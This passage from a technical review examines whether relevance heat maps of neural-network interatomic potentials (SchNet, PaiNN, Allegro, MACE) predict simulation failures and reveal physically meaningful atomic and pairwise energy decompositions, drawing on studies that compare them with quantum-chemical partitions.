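| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Interaction range (Å) | Average many-bodyness | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 8.55 | 0.70 | 22 of 30 |
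| 2 | 7.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 5.57 | 0.54 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 4.03 | 0.80 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 2.92 | 1.00 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.57 | 1.70 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer network is the best evidence that the maps can warn of unstable simulations. It had the same force error as the two-layer network, yet 22 of its simulations failed and none of the two-layer network's did. The one-layer network's map showed interactions that stopped weakening with distance beyond about 5 ångströms.

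The maps add less for the four networks other than the one-layer network. Among these four, networks with higher force or energy errors never had fewer failures than those with lower errors. The researchers describe the differences in force error between the stable and unstable networks as negligible, but the force errors would still have identified the four- and five-layer networks as the worst of the four.

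The five-layer network also counts against the idea that an implausible fall in interaction strength with distance predicts failure. Its interactions weakened fastest, which was not an obvious warning sign, yet 11 of its simulations failed. Esders and colleagues suggested its high many-bodyness as a possible reason only after they knew about these failures. At some distances below 8 ångströms, its many-bodyness exceeded 4, which means a difference in strength of more than 10,000-fold. They consider this unphysical, but had no threshold for excessive many-bodyness.

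In their preprint, Esders and colleagues also report that the five-layer network had an average many-bodyness of 2.30 before training, when its weights were still random, and that training lowered it to 1.70. So the high value came at least partly from the network's design.

The interaction range has a similar problem. A network with more layers has many more walks, so each walk tends to have a smaller share of the relevance and fewer walks reach the 0.1 percent threshold. The range can shrink for this reason alone. The researchers also calculated a measure without a threshold,

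$$\Big(\sum_W p(W)\, d(W)^4\Big)^{1/4}$$

which gives extra weight to long walks. It also fell as they added layers, but only from 4.41 to 2.29 ångströms, compared with a fall from 8.55 to 2.57 for the range in the table.

Esders and colleagues included extreme designs to make the differences easy to see, and chemists already knew that cutoffs of around 5 ångströms work well. A harder test would use many networks of ordinary design. Researchers would use the maps to predict which networks will fail, record those predictions before running the simulations, and then check whether the maps predicted the failures better than the force errors did.

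### How much of the fall is learned

Many forces between atoms follow a power law. The force between two electric charges falls with distance $r$ as $r^{-2}$, and the weak attraction called London dispersion falls as $r^{-7}$. Esders and colleagues therefore expected interaction strength to follow a power law too, but an exponential curve fitted better in all the networks with two to five layers. Two of these networks had no failed simulations, so a network can be stable in this test without following the expected law.

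The exponential fall in interaction strength comes partly from the number of walks that link two atoms. In a long chain where each atom exchanges messages only with itself and its two neighbours, a three-layer network has 40 walks that visit a given pair of neighbouring atoms, 14 that visit a pair two steps apart, 2 that visit a pair three steps apart, and none that visit a pair four steps apart. Interaction strength is summed over walks, so it would fall steeply even if every walk had the same relevance. A plausible-looking fall is therefore weak evidence that a network with a short cutoff has learned any physics.

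Training worked against this fall by lengthening the interactions in all five networks, including the one-layer network, whose interactions were probably already too long. In the three-layer network, much of the increase came after the test error had almost stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a network first learns from each atom's immediate surroundings and needs information from farther away only to remove the last bit of error.

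Esders and colleagues concluded from the network without a smooth cutoff that networks won't learn the correct falloff with distance unless their design enforces it. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They trained an ordinary transformer on atomic coordinates, with no cutoff and no graph. Its attention weights fell with distance $r$, roughly as $1/r^2$ in the early layers and $1/r$ in the later ones. In the early layers, attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cutoffs that researchers usually choose by hand.

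They also gave real molecular structures artificial energies by adding up $1/r^\alpha$ over all pairs of atoms, with $\alpha$ equal to 1, 2 or 4, and trained a separate transformer for each value. The rate at which attention fell with distance closely tracked $\alpha$, although small models trained on little data did not match its exact value. Larger models trained on more data came closer.

The training data may explain why the two studies disagree. Esders and colleagues used a single peptide, in which only a few pairs of atoms are ever far apart, whereas Kreiman and colleagues used a large collection that included biomolecules, metal complexes and electrolytes. But the studies didn't measure the same thing, because attention weights aren't relevance scores, for the reasons discussed for language models. Kreiman and colleagues also found that some attention heads gave more weight to distant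 atoms than to near ones, so a rise with distance in one part of a network isn't necessarily a fault.

### The disagreement over nitrogen

A result on QM9 gives more reason for caution. Esders and colleagues averaged the interaction strengths for each pair of elements at distances below 1.6 ångströms, where most pairs are bonded. For energy prediction, nitrogen–nitrogen pairs had the strongest interactions in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN. At longer distances, nitrogen–nitrogen interactions were also weak in PaiNN, but they were the strongest in SchNet and in the networks trained on other properties. Otherwise, the two architectures agreed better at longer distances than on bonds.

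The researchers couldn't say which ranking was right. A chemist with only one of the networks could easily have mistaken its map for a fact about nitrogen. PaiNN and SO3Net gave similar maps for water and methane, which shows that two architectures can agree, but not that they usually do.

### Why the total doesn't determine the parts

Both rankings may come from accurate networks, because training checks only the total energy and not each atom's share. In a molecule with two atoms, a second network could add any constant $c$ to the first network's energy for A and subtract it from the energy for B:

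$$E = (E_A + c) + (E_B - c) = E_A + E_B$$

The forces are the same too, because they depend only on the total energy. The shift could vary with the distance between the atoms, as long as the amount added to A is subtracted from B. Measuring energies or forces can't distinguish the two networks, but their heat maps can differ because LRP starts from the atoms' contributions.

In *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023) found a real case in gallium arsenide. They trained models on structures with equal numbers of gallium and arsenic atoms. In these structures, adding any constant to every gallium atom's contribution and subtracting it from every arsenic atom's leaves the totals unchanged, so the division between the two elements was almost arbitrary. Replacing a tenth of the training data with structures that had a different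 ratio largely fixed this, because the shifts no longer cancel out. With two gallium atoms and one arsenic atom, for example, a shift of 2 would change the predicted total by 2 and make it wrong.

They measure how firmly the data fix an atomic energy by forcing it to change by a small amount $\epsilon$ and letting the rest of the model adjust. The training error $L$ then rises as

$$L(\epsilon) \approx L_0 + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{LPR}\;\epsilon^2$$

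where LPR stands for local prediction rigidity. If it is near zero, the model can change that atom's energy at almost no cost. In diamond, every atom has the same surroundings, so each must get an equal share of the total, and the LPR is high.

Chong and colleagues also trained committees of ten models and compared the energies they predicted for each atom. The predictions varied most for atoms with a low LPR, both in a small neural network and in simpler models. The uncertainty in an atom's energy can be much larger than the error in the total energy per atom. In disordered silicon, adding structures with defects to the training data reduced the estimated uncertainty for some defect atoms by up to 112 millielectronvolts (meV), while the error in the total energy was 3 to 6 meV per atom.

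Better training data can therefore make the atomic energies more consistent. *Atomic energy mapping of neural network potential* (2019) makes the stronger claim that networks infer reference atomic energies from the totals, and do so better when researchers choose the training data carefully. But varied data can't remove every ambiguity. A network could move one unit of energy from the carbon to the nitrogen for every carbon–nitrogen bond, and the total would stay the same in every molecule. SchNet and PaiNN could differ in this way on QM9 without either making worse predictions, although the attribution method may also treat the two architectures differently.

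*IANN* (2026), a package for building force fields, calculates how much each atom's energy varies across an ensemble of models, in order to locate uncertainty on particular atoms. A large variation could be a warning that the models are unreliable for that atom. But it could also mean that they divide the same total energy differently among the atoms, which would do no harm in a simulation.

### Comparing the parts with quantum chemistry

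Esders and colleagues suggest that a quantum-mechanical division of a molecule's energy could one day show which interaction strengths are right. Shimamura and Nomura (2026), in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, compared such a division with that of a network based on Allegro, a newer design than SchNet and PaiNN. They used Interacting Quantum Atoms (IQA), which divides the energy into a part within each atom and a part for each pair of atoms. IQA is one convention among several, so a network that divides the energy differently isn't necessarily wrong.

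They trained one version of the network on total energies and forces alone, and another on those plus the IQA energies within atoms. The table shows these IQA energies for three atoms in one molecule, in electronvolts (eV).

| Atom | IQA | Trained on totals and forces | Also trained on atomic energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 5.7 | −4.9 | 5.6 |
| Carbon | 16.9 | −5.0 | 16.3 |
| Oxygen | 5.8 | −3.3 | 5.9 |

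The network trained without atomic energies even got their signs wrong. Its average error across the test molecules was 12.3 eV per atom, compared with 0.2 for the version trained with them. Yet the two versions had almost the same average force errors, 0.082 and 0.084 eV/Å. Force errors are therefore almost useless for judging whether a network's atomic energies match IQA.

The pair energies from the version trained on atomic energies also correlated with IQA's at 0.93, although its training included no pair energies. But it rarely gave a pair a positive, or destabilising, energy. For pairs of oxygen atoms, the average error was 5.7 eV, almost entirely because the network treated destabilising pairs as stabilising.

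In *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied larger groups of atoms. They trained three kinds of network on clusters of eight hydrogen atoms. They divided each predicted energy among pairs, triplets and larger groups by running the network on each group separately and subtracting the contributions of the smaller groups inside it. In the quantum calculations, the contributions alternated in sign and grew with group size. In MACE, a widely used message-passing network, groups of more than four atoms contributed little. In a transformer called PET, the contributions kept alternating in sign and did not shrink toward zero as the groups got larger.

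None of the networks matched the quantum calculations, although all had energy errors below 0.025 eV per atom. This method doesn't use LRP, so a flaw in LRP can't explain the disagreement. However, the networks were trained on eight-atom clusters, so small groups in empty space are unlike their training data. Bonneau and colleagues had the same difficulty with pairs taken out of a liquid.

It is also unclear whether a more physical division helps a network with unfamiliar molecules. *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials* (2024) reports that networks better at recovering atomic energies also transferred better to unseen systems. But when Shimamura and Nomura added larger molecules to the training data and tested on still larger ones, the network trained on atomic energies predicted total energies and forces only about as well as an ordinary Allegro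 network.
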